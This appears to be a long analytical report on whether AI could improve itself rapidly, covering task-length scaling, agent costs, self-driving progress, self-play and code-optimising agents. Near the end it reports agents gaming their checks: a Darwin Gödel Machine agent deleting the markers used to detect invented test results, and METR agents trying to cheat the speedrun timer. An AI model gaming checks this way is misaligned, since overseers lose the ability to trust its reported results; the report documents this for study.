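For a success rate of 50 percent, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps the model can complete |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent makes it able to complete tasks ten times as long, though a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point. The length of the tasks it can complete could therefore keep doubling on a regular schedule while its accuracy per step rose by less each time.

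The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, regardless of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects itself. To see how real models behave, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested seven open models from two families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and at first had them answer without intermediate reasoning.

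All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model's accuracy on the whole task fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a constant 99 percent accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to diminish. The team did not fit a scaling law to this result because it had at most four model sizes from each family.

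The models failed so early because they got worse as they went along. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning, and it persisted in models with more than 200 billion parameters. It disappeared in reasoning models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when the entire history was wrong. So the assumption that errors are independent fails badly for the older kind of model but holds up better for the reasoning models that companies now rely on.

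In a final experiment, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn, with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula applied exactly, GPT-5 would have been about 99.99 percent accurate per step and Claude 99.95 percent. That difference would hardly show up in a short test, even though GPT-5 completed a task five times as long as Claude did.

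Adding up numbers is very different from doing research, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Real tasks allow several good plans, and the number and difficulty of the steps depend on the plan the model chooses. Some mistakes are also easy to notice and undo, and the formula is too pessimistic in those cases.

The argument also leaves out how much compute greater accuracy takes. To complete tasks ten times as long just as reliably, a model needs a tenth of the error rate per step. If that error rate fell with compute as slowly as the reducible loss in the corrected Chinchilla formula, this would take about 400,000 times the compute. More compute would then bring the same diminishing returns in task length as in text prediction, unless the error rate per step falls much faster than the loss does.

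### What longer tasks cost

Measured time horizons have grown much faster than that. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. This rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a sixtyfold increase in under two and a half years. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, the estimate is at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer measure how fast the horizon is growing.

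METR-style tasks may be easier than the work that matters for self-improvement. Naam compares them with figures from inside OpenAI, where models completed research tasks of about 15 minutes with an 80 percent success rate and no human help. The July figure was about the same as the average for the first seven months of 2026. Extrapolating from ECI scores, he expects GPT-6 Astra to complete METR-style tasks of about 11 hours at the same success rate. He acknowledges that the two kinds of task differ. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents harder 15-minute tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a longer time horizon on the benchmark means an equal gain in research ability.

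Longer tasks can also be expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, from December 2025, Ord calculates an hourly rate for AI: the cost of a task divided by the time a person would need for it. He uses a METR chart that shows how far each model gets as it spends more on inference. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. At their most economical task length, the models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40, for o3. Near the limit of what each could do, the price rose steeply:

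| Model | Task length | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |

A model still fails about half the time on tasks of these lengths. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, so Ord suspects that companies achieved part of the trend by spending more on each task. He calls this moderate evidence. The chart covered few models, and some of OpenAI's prices were METR's estimates, which may have been several times too high.

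Epoch AI replies that Ord looks only at models that were the best available when they came out. The price of reaching any fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, as companies train smaller models to imitate larger ones and chips improve. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI concedes that small models trained this way can be brittle and tend to do best on benchmarks, so the real decline in price may be slower.

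Both trends matter for self-improvement. A company that wants its newest model to do research must pay the high price of a frontier model. But if last year's model is good enough for a task, such as running routine experiments, the same budget buys several times as much of that work each year as it did the year before.

### Does rising cost refute a runaway?

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that rising costs are enough to reject Good's intelligence explosion. He reasons that if AI were improving itself, each improvement should take less human and computational effort than the last. Instead, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on the MMLU benchmark fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He concludes that progress depends on people supplying ever larger inputs,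 and that this refutes "the core mechanism" of the theory.

The figures are weak evidence even for diminishing returns. MMLU scores can't go above 100 percent, so the yearly gain has to shrink as models approach the top. A model that goes from 50 to 66.1 percent eliminates about 32 percent of its errors. One that goes from 88 to 91.6 percent eliminates 30 percent, even though it gains only 3.6 points. The spending series combines estimates from several investment trackers with a projection. Spending can also rise because investors expect large profits, not just because each improvement costs more.

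El Louadi also plots a smooth line of AI progress since 2012, with no sign of the upward turn that a runaway would produce. But he calculated the expected losses on this line from the growth of training compute, using the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, rather than measuring actual losses. As long as compute grew smoothly, the line would be smooth whether or not AI had begun to improve itself.

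Scaling laws support diminishing returns much better than MMLU does, but even if El Louadi is right about them, his conclusion doesn't follow. A runaway requires each improvement to take less time than the last, which can happen even when each one takes more effort. This happened in one case of the earlier example with Bostrom's fraction, where the AI's research ability rose faster than the work each gain required. Judging whether a runaway will occur therefore requires comparing the rising effort needed for each improvement with how much each better model adds to the effort that goes into the next. Neither MMLU scores nor spending measures how much each model adds.

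Ord, who thinks returns to scaling are extremely poor, doesn't rule out self-improvement either. In the Forethought essay, he suggests that companies may keep scaling, however inefficiently, until their models are good enough to look for better algorithms themselves. He compares this to reaching the bottom of an escalator, which would then carry AI up some number of floors before stopping.

El Louadi is more convincing when he says that a runaway had not begun by November 2025. He writes that no system had kept improving itself without people, and that human researchers had come up with all the major design advances since 2023. This is a fair objection to the view that the rapid progress of those years was the start of an explosion. But because people did nearly all of the research in those years, we can learn a good deal from the record about how AI improves with more money and chips, and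 very little about how it would improve with more AI systems doing research.

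## What do self-driving cars show about progress in a narrow domain?

Engineers have tried to automate driving for about forty years, so self-driving cars have a much longer record than AI systems that do research. Outsiders can also check part of that record through crash reports. People who doubt that AI will soon transform research often cite the long delay between the first impressive demonstrations of self-driving cars and a usable service. But driverless mileage has multiplied in the past few years, which people who expect fast progress can cite.

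### From demonstration to service

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the history of self-driving cars in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close.

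In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In October 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the company missed that deadline. Google's project, which began in 2009 and later became the company Waymo, did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. Waymo expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute that American car insurers fund.

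Waymo's driverless mileage has grown fast since then. Its cars drove only 65,000 miles without anyone at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) report a total of 7.1 million miles by October 2023 in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, and Waymo reports 271 million by June 2026. That is nearly fourfold growth a year from October 2023 to June 2026. The fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to EVwire (2026), so it takes little more than two days to cover the 1.3 million miles that Google's test cars drove between 2009 and 2015.

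Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week. Nearly half the miles carried no passenger, so the service is still some way from using its cars efficiently.

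Forecasts based on the fast years have also gone wrong. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* projected a million by early 2026 if the rate continued. Waymo was probably still short of a million in September, because it had 357,000 weekly rides in California, which has accounted for more than half of its driverless miles.

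Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in China. These companies' driving is much harder to judge because outsiders cannot calculate how often their cars crash per mile. In the United States, companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

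### Rare situations and the problem of proof

Most driving is routine, and a system that handles the routine parts can give a flawless demonstration. The hard part is what engineers call the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together fairly common. Suppose a car encounters a man waving traffic around a fallen tree once every 10 million miles on average. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, so there was only about a 12 percent chance that they had encountered this. If there are a thousand situations this rare, a car encounters one of them every 10,000 miles on average, and teaching it to handle any one of them removes only a thousandth of the problem.

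Rare failures are also hard to measure. For *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as people. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If the chance of a death in any mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, this chance must be at most 5 percent when *F* equals the human rate:

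n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take far longer, because it requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer car has fewer deaths per mile, so it needs even more miles for an equally precise estimate.

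Waymo must have passed 275 million driverless miles in early July 2026. If nobody has died in a crash involving one of its cars, that is enough to show that its death rate is no higher than the national rate. It would need about 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two. The national rate also includes motorways, motorcycles and trucks, so it is a poor comparison for robotaxis on city streets.

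The useful evidence so far is about injuries, because they are much more common than deaths, and a few million miles of driving are enough to compare injury rates.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Before there were enough driverless miles for such a comparison, many people judged companies by their disengagements, the times when a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each one. A company can improve its count by testing on easier roads or telling its drivers to intervene less, even if the software stays the same. An intervention made out of caution also counts as much as one that prevents a crash. Fortune (2016) reported Google's estimate that its safety drivers had prevented the cars from causing an accident 13 times, but identifying those cases requires working out what each car would have done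 without the driver. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes regulators' monitoring data, which reveal operational events, from studies that adjust for mileage and driving conditions, which support stronger comparisons.

Waymo's researchers compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), their latest peer-reviewed study of this kind. They sorted crashes into eleven types and built the human baseline from police-reported crashes and state mileage records. The baseline includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Human Progress reports that Waymo's cars had injury crashes at intersections 96 percent less often than human drivers, and injury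 crashes with pedestrians 92 percent less often.

Waymo has since applied the same methods to its mileage through June 2026. The approximate intervals below are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, treating the human crash rate as exact.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
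| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. The first row depends on Waymo's use of a national estimate that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be smaller but still large, at about 74 percent.

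IIHS provides an outside check, although it also relies on Waymo's mileage. It reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure. Police-reportable crashes were 76 percent less frequent in Phoenix and 35 percent less frequent in San Francisco, but 4 percent more frequent in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what counts as reportable may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco.

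Streetsblog also considers the average human driver far too low a bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. An insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles partly addresses this objection. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because mileage records don't separate them from other drivers.

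Waymo's advantage over human drivers has hardly changed in recent years. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 7.1 million miles and has 82 percent fewer now, after 38 times the mileage. Waymo moved into new cities in that time, so its driving system may have improved while its task got harder. Better driving also can't prevent every crash. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and IIHS found that Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, so in most of these collisions another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind.

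### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the long delay a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and so on. He thinks every nine takes the same amount of work, and he roughly recalls that his team got through two or three in five years at Tesla.

The table applies his rule to the chance that a car drives a mile without failing.

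| Units of work | Success rate per mile | Gain in success rate, in percentage points | Failures per million miles | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | | 100,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 99% | 9 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.09 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.009 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 0.0009 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The same car's progress appears to stall after the second unit of work if we plot its success rate, but it looks exponential if we plot miles per failure, which increase tenfold with every unit. The earlier arithmetic of language models, in which slightly better accuracy per step allowed much longer tasks, has the same structure.

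Which column to use depends on the question. Failures per million miles matter most for measuring the harm a fleet does, and the second nine prevents 90,000 of them while the sixth prevents nine. Waymo prefers crashes per mile for this reason. Miles per failure is more informative about whether a car needs a driver. A car that fails every 10,000 miles is a thousand times better than one that fails every 10, but both need a driver. The first several nines produce almost no driverless rides, and then one more can open up a market. This would explain why a field with steady technical progress seemed to stagnate until about 2020 and then take off.

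Today's systems vary widely on this scale. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they checked for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. That is a gap of three nines, or five to eight years of work at the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers is an advantage of only about three quarters of a nine.

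Karpathy bases his rule on experience and offers no measurements for it. Waymo's nearly constant advantage since 2023 doesn't fit the rule well, at least for injury crashes, though crashes caused by other drivers hide some of the improvement. Karpathy also doesn't specify what the work consists of. If each nine takes the same number of engineer-years but ten times as much computing and data as the last, returns per engineer-year stay constant while the company's returns on its total spending fall.

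### More computing and more cars

Waymo has studied how more computing affects its models. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models to predict how the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around a car will move over the next 11 seconds. The training data came from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models.

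As training compute increased, the prediction error fell toward a floor along a power law, the same form that Hoffmann and colleagues used for text. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floor mostly reflects a limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models, rather than a real limit on how predictable traffic is.

The team then adapted the models from predicting traffic to steering a simulated car through 30-second scenes. They counted a scene as a failure if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Models trained with more compute failed less often, again roughly following a power law with a floor. Earlier studies, by contrast, had often found that better prediction did not lead to better driving. But the experiments covered only a little over a hundredfold range of compute, which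 the researchers say is too narrow to establish a law for driving performance. Their measure also rewards driving like a person, so the results provide little evidence about how a car would become much safer than a human driver.

A power law is less favourable than Karpathy's rule. If failures fell with the square root of an input, each additional nine of reliability would require multiplying that input by 100. Nines could still arrive on a regular schedule if the input grew fast enough, as training compute did for language models.

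For driving, data may be scarcer than compute. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for a given amount of compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more examples. One likely reason is that most recorded driving is uneventful, such as going straight, and a model has little left to learn from it. Recordings of other road users can supply some of the missing data. In a separate experiment, a model learned about as much from watching ten miles of other vehicles' driving as from two or three miles of a Waymo safety driver's own driving. Waymo's sensors recorded all of these other vehicles, so footage from elsewhere may be less useful.

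A growing fleet helps with the long tail because its cars can share what they learn. Waymo can copy improved driving software to every car, whereas a person who learns to handle an unusual junction doesn't pass that skill on to other drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that 220 million miles equal more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet adds another lifetime about every day and a half. It would encounter a case like the man at the fallen tree every two or three weeks, while Google's early test cars would probably never have encountered one.

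This fleet learning creates a feedback loop: a better driver can serve more cities, which bring in more data, which help improve the driver. But the loop is weak if returns to data diminish steeply enough. Suppose failures fall with the square root of total mileage. Waymo would then need 27 billion miles for its next nine, about 1 percent of what Americans drive in a year. At the current weekly mileage, this would take about 130 years. If total mileage kept growing nearly fourfold a year, it would take about three and a half years, but Waymo would have to keep adding cars, depots and cities. Waymo can easily copy its software to more cars, but each additional mile of experience still requires a physical car on a road. A flaw in new software would also affect every car, so Waymo has to check each version before release.

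### What carries over to AI research

Getting better at driving does not enable software to design its successor. When Waymo's software avoids more crashes, the company gets more data and revenue, but its engineers and researchers become no more capable. People did the research, as they did for the earlier language models. The forty-year history of self-driving cars is therefore weak evidence against runaway growth, which is supposed to happen when AI improves its own successors.

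Errors are also less of a problem in AI research than in driving. A car has to get almost every mile right, but an AI system can try a hundred changes to a training recipe and keep the one that works, if it can tell which one that is. A computer can often check this easily, as it can in games and code optimisation. Partial automation is also more useful in research. A car that needs help every 10,000 miles still requires someone in the driver's seat, but a research agent that fails a third of the time can save a lot of work if people spot the failures quickly.

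Patel suggested two further differences in the interview. Self-driving teams spent many years getting computers to recognise objects and cope with unfamiliar scenes, whereas current AI models already have much of this ability from their general training. Running another copy of a model also costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed with the second point and said that software is vastly easier to change than anything physical. He was less sure about the first because he still sees large gaps in what current models can do.

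He also thinks serious software has a long tail, as driving does. A mistake in a program can expose the personal data of millions of people, so a company can't accept code that is right only most of the time. Patel estimated that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. A coding system that worked a thousand times as fast as a person would do seven years of work in less than three days. To go seven calendar years between serious mistakes, it would need three more nines of reliability than a person.

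AI companies face the same problem in parts of their work. An error in a small experiment wastes a few hours of computing, but an unnoticed error in a final training run could waste months. Lambert's estimate that most of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last few percent of performance also resembles the march of nines. The comparison with driving is therefore strongest for work where failures do a lot of damage or are hard to notice, such as large training runs and security, and weakest for experiments that a computer can score. It gives more reason to doubt that people will be removed from AI research early than to doubt that research will speed up greatly while they are still involved.

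Driverless cars still depend on people. Karpathy points to the remote centres that support robotaxis and says, "we haven't actually removed the person, we've moved them". He admits he doesn't know the details of Waymo's operation, and Kusano and colleagues describe the service as having no human driver in the car or remotely. But Waymo's remote staff do give cars advice in ambiguous situations, and the company maps an area in detail before it carries passengers there. How much labour a robotaxi saves depends on how many cars each remote worker can support. For an AI company, the corresponding number is how many research agents one person can supervise without missing important mistakes.

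## What happens when software improves itself on a well-defined task?

The longest runs of self-improvement without human help have been in board games. The rules of chess define the goal completely, and a computer can check who has won with very little computation. Improving a piece of code is similar when a computer can time the code and test whether it still works.

### Learning from its own games

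AlphaZero, which Google's AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and random moves. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who was likely to win. A search used these estimates to look several moves ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. AlphaZero used this search to play both sides of each game, a method researchers call self-play. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's moves and the game's winner. With a better network, the search found better moves, which became the next training examples.

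AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. It learned so quickly partly because DeepMind used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate its training games. Its rating rose steeply at first, then changed little during another five hours of training. Nobody knows what perfect chess looks like, so the plateau could mean either that AlphaZero was close to perfect or that its method could not improve it further.

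Andy Jones (2021) could tell these apart in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* because he used Hex, which existing software can play perfectly on small boards. In Hex, two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained AlphaZero-style players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On each board, the players needed a minimum amount of compute to do better than random. Above that, their rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, until they reached perfect play. In the range where ratings rose, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games.

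The compute needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each step up in board size. If that pattern continued, a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much as a 9×9 board. So the same method can look close to perfect play or far from it, depending on how hard the problem is.

Self-play is recursive only in a limited sense. A better player produces better training games, but the learning method, which people designed, stays the same however well the program plays.

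### Programs that rewrite programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google introduced in 2025, comes closer to improving itself. It uses Gemini, Google's language model, to propose changes to code. A separate program scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that AlphaEvolve sped up one of the kernels used to train Gemini by 23 percent. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing worldwide.

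The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only about 1 percent. The two figures together imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, so, by Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, it rises by 1 percent about every three days. Gemini did help speed up its own training through AlphaEvolve, but this gain was far too small to cause runaway growth.

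Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that edits itself more directly. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model plus instructions and tools for working on software. At each step, the system picks an agent from its archive and has that agent change its own code, usually in response to tasks it failed. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. After 80 steps, the best score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

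The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts and choose the best one. These changes also helped when the researchers switched to a different language model. But the language model and the procedure for choosing which agents to modify stayed fixed, so the system could improve how it used a model but could not train a more able one. In a side experiment meant to stop agents from inventing the results of tests they had not run, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect invented results.

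### How much room the code leaves

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

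More recent models have gained less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports speed-ups of 70 times for Mythos 5 and 69 times for Opus 5 on what appears to be the same task. Anthropic also introduced a harder version that starts from already optimised code. Mythos 5 made that code a further 8 times faster, and Opus 5 made it 14 times faster. Opus 5 therefore seems to be the better optimiser, and the easier version probably no longer leaves enough room for improvement to show the difference.

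People also face diminishing returns on such tasks. For another of Anthropic's tests, where the goal is to speed up a kernel, the company estimates that a person would need one hour to reach a 4× speed-up, eight hours to reach 200× and forty hours to reach 300×. The last 32 hours would therefore multiply the speed by only 1.5. Opus 5 reached a 449× speed-up on this test.

Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and recommends using the results only to compare models with one another and with people. The results don't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 50 times as fast. Andrej Karpathy got a much smaller gain when he let an agent work on his code for training a small language model. Over two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by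 about 11 percent. Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand and had missed all these improvements.

The gains are smaller still on code that many experts have optimised. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under 2. In April, METR (2026) noted that four recent improvements were credited to AI agents.

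### When people become better value

In a study published in July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to measure what it calls an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person produce the same improvement. The agent is better value for smaller budgets and the person for larger ones.

METR first estimated what people's improvements cost. Two leading contributors said they had spent about 140 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8 percent faster. METR also asked a language model to judge how long every record had taken, and scaled up the answers because the model tended to underestimate. Both methods gave roughly 15 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed. METR valued the work at $150 an hour and rounded the cost of each 1 percent gain to $2,500.

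This cost stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. One contributor said that good ideas were getting harder to find but that better tools and intuition made up for it. METR found the stability surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range. Progress had been much cheaper in the early months, when contributors mostly brought in known techniques and a 1 percent improvement cost about $200.

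METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to cover their own running costs and 32 chips for experiments. They started from a March 2026 record training time of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no real gain when it repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster, whereas $10,000 of human labour would be expected to gain about 4 percent.

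The comparison is harsh on the agents in one respect. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of their costs, but METR left computing out of the human figure because contributors had spent little on it. A more economical set-up would lower the agents' costs, though METR doubts that it would lead to much larger speed-ups, because most of the gains came early in the runs. The horizon is also very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work:

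| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating what research would cost. They also apply only to agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. If a future model remained better value than people at every budget, it would have no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this were true across all frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

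### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation for why agents start fast and then fall behind. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple but picks slowly. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach. The share left on the tree is then

λe^(−h − a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

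Here h is the amount spent on people multiplied by the rate at which they find apples, and a is the same for robots. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can. Suppose the robot reaches 40 percent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast for the same money:

| Units of money spent | Apples picked by a robot alone | Apples picked by a person alone |
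|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 20 | 40% | 86% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about 5 units. Spending another 5 on the robot would yield almost nothing, so two robots are not worth two people. A sensible buyer would switch to people even earlier, after about 1.8 units, because the next unit would then buy more apple picking from a person. By that point the robot would have picked a third of the apples, which would have cost about 4 units with a person.

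After the switch, people pick the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as before. Each new agent therefore brings a one-time jump but does not permanently speed up research. The standard models of AI-assisted research predict a lasting acceleration because they assume that AI either makes every researcher more productive or fully replaces them. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look fairly smooth in practice, because companies release new models often, people's discoveries create new openings for agents, and AI also helps people directly.

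The NanoGPT results broadly fit this picture. The older models gained nothing and the newer ones gained a little, as we would expect if the robots had grown taller. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling adding roughly the same gain. Their progress slowed less sharply than this picture predicts for a robot that has cleared every branch it can reach. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that reach only loosely, at about a week of a professional's work in one place and about a month in another.

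Runaway growth becomes possible if the improvements an agent finds make the next agent more capable, as if the robot grew taller by eating the apples it picked. Whether growth runs away depends on how many new apples come within reach for each one eaten. If ten apples make the robot tall enough to reach eight more, those eight bring 6.4, and so on, and the robot stops after about fifty. If ten lead to twelve, and twelve to 14.4, every round is larger than the last. The ratio can change as the robot grows, because apples may be sparser higher up the tree. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how dense the available improvements are.

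### From checkable tasks to research

The number of easy improvements left to find probably varies a good deal between kinds of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at finding better prompts and better software around a finished model, because each attempt is cheap to test. They expect agents to do less well in pre-training, where testing whether an idea still works at full scale can be expensive.

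Checking an improvement takes many runs, even on a simple task. Training times vary by chance, so METR's study tested each claimed improvement more than 40 times. At 86 seconds per run, this takes about an hour. METR notes that for a change to the pre-training of a frontier model, even the first reliable answer might take millions of dollars of computing. Companies can test such changes on small models first, but then they have to trust that the results will carry over to larger ones.

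The check also has to measure what people want. In early versions of the task, some agents tried to cheat, so METR moved the timer and the scoring into files the agents could not edit. GPT-5.5 still saved time by freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which helps in the speedrun but hardly anywhere else. The competition's maintainer judged that about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60 percent of Opus 4.8's came from changes worth accepting. He liked some of the changes, especially a faster way of loading data, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

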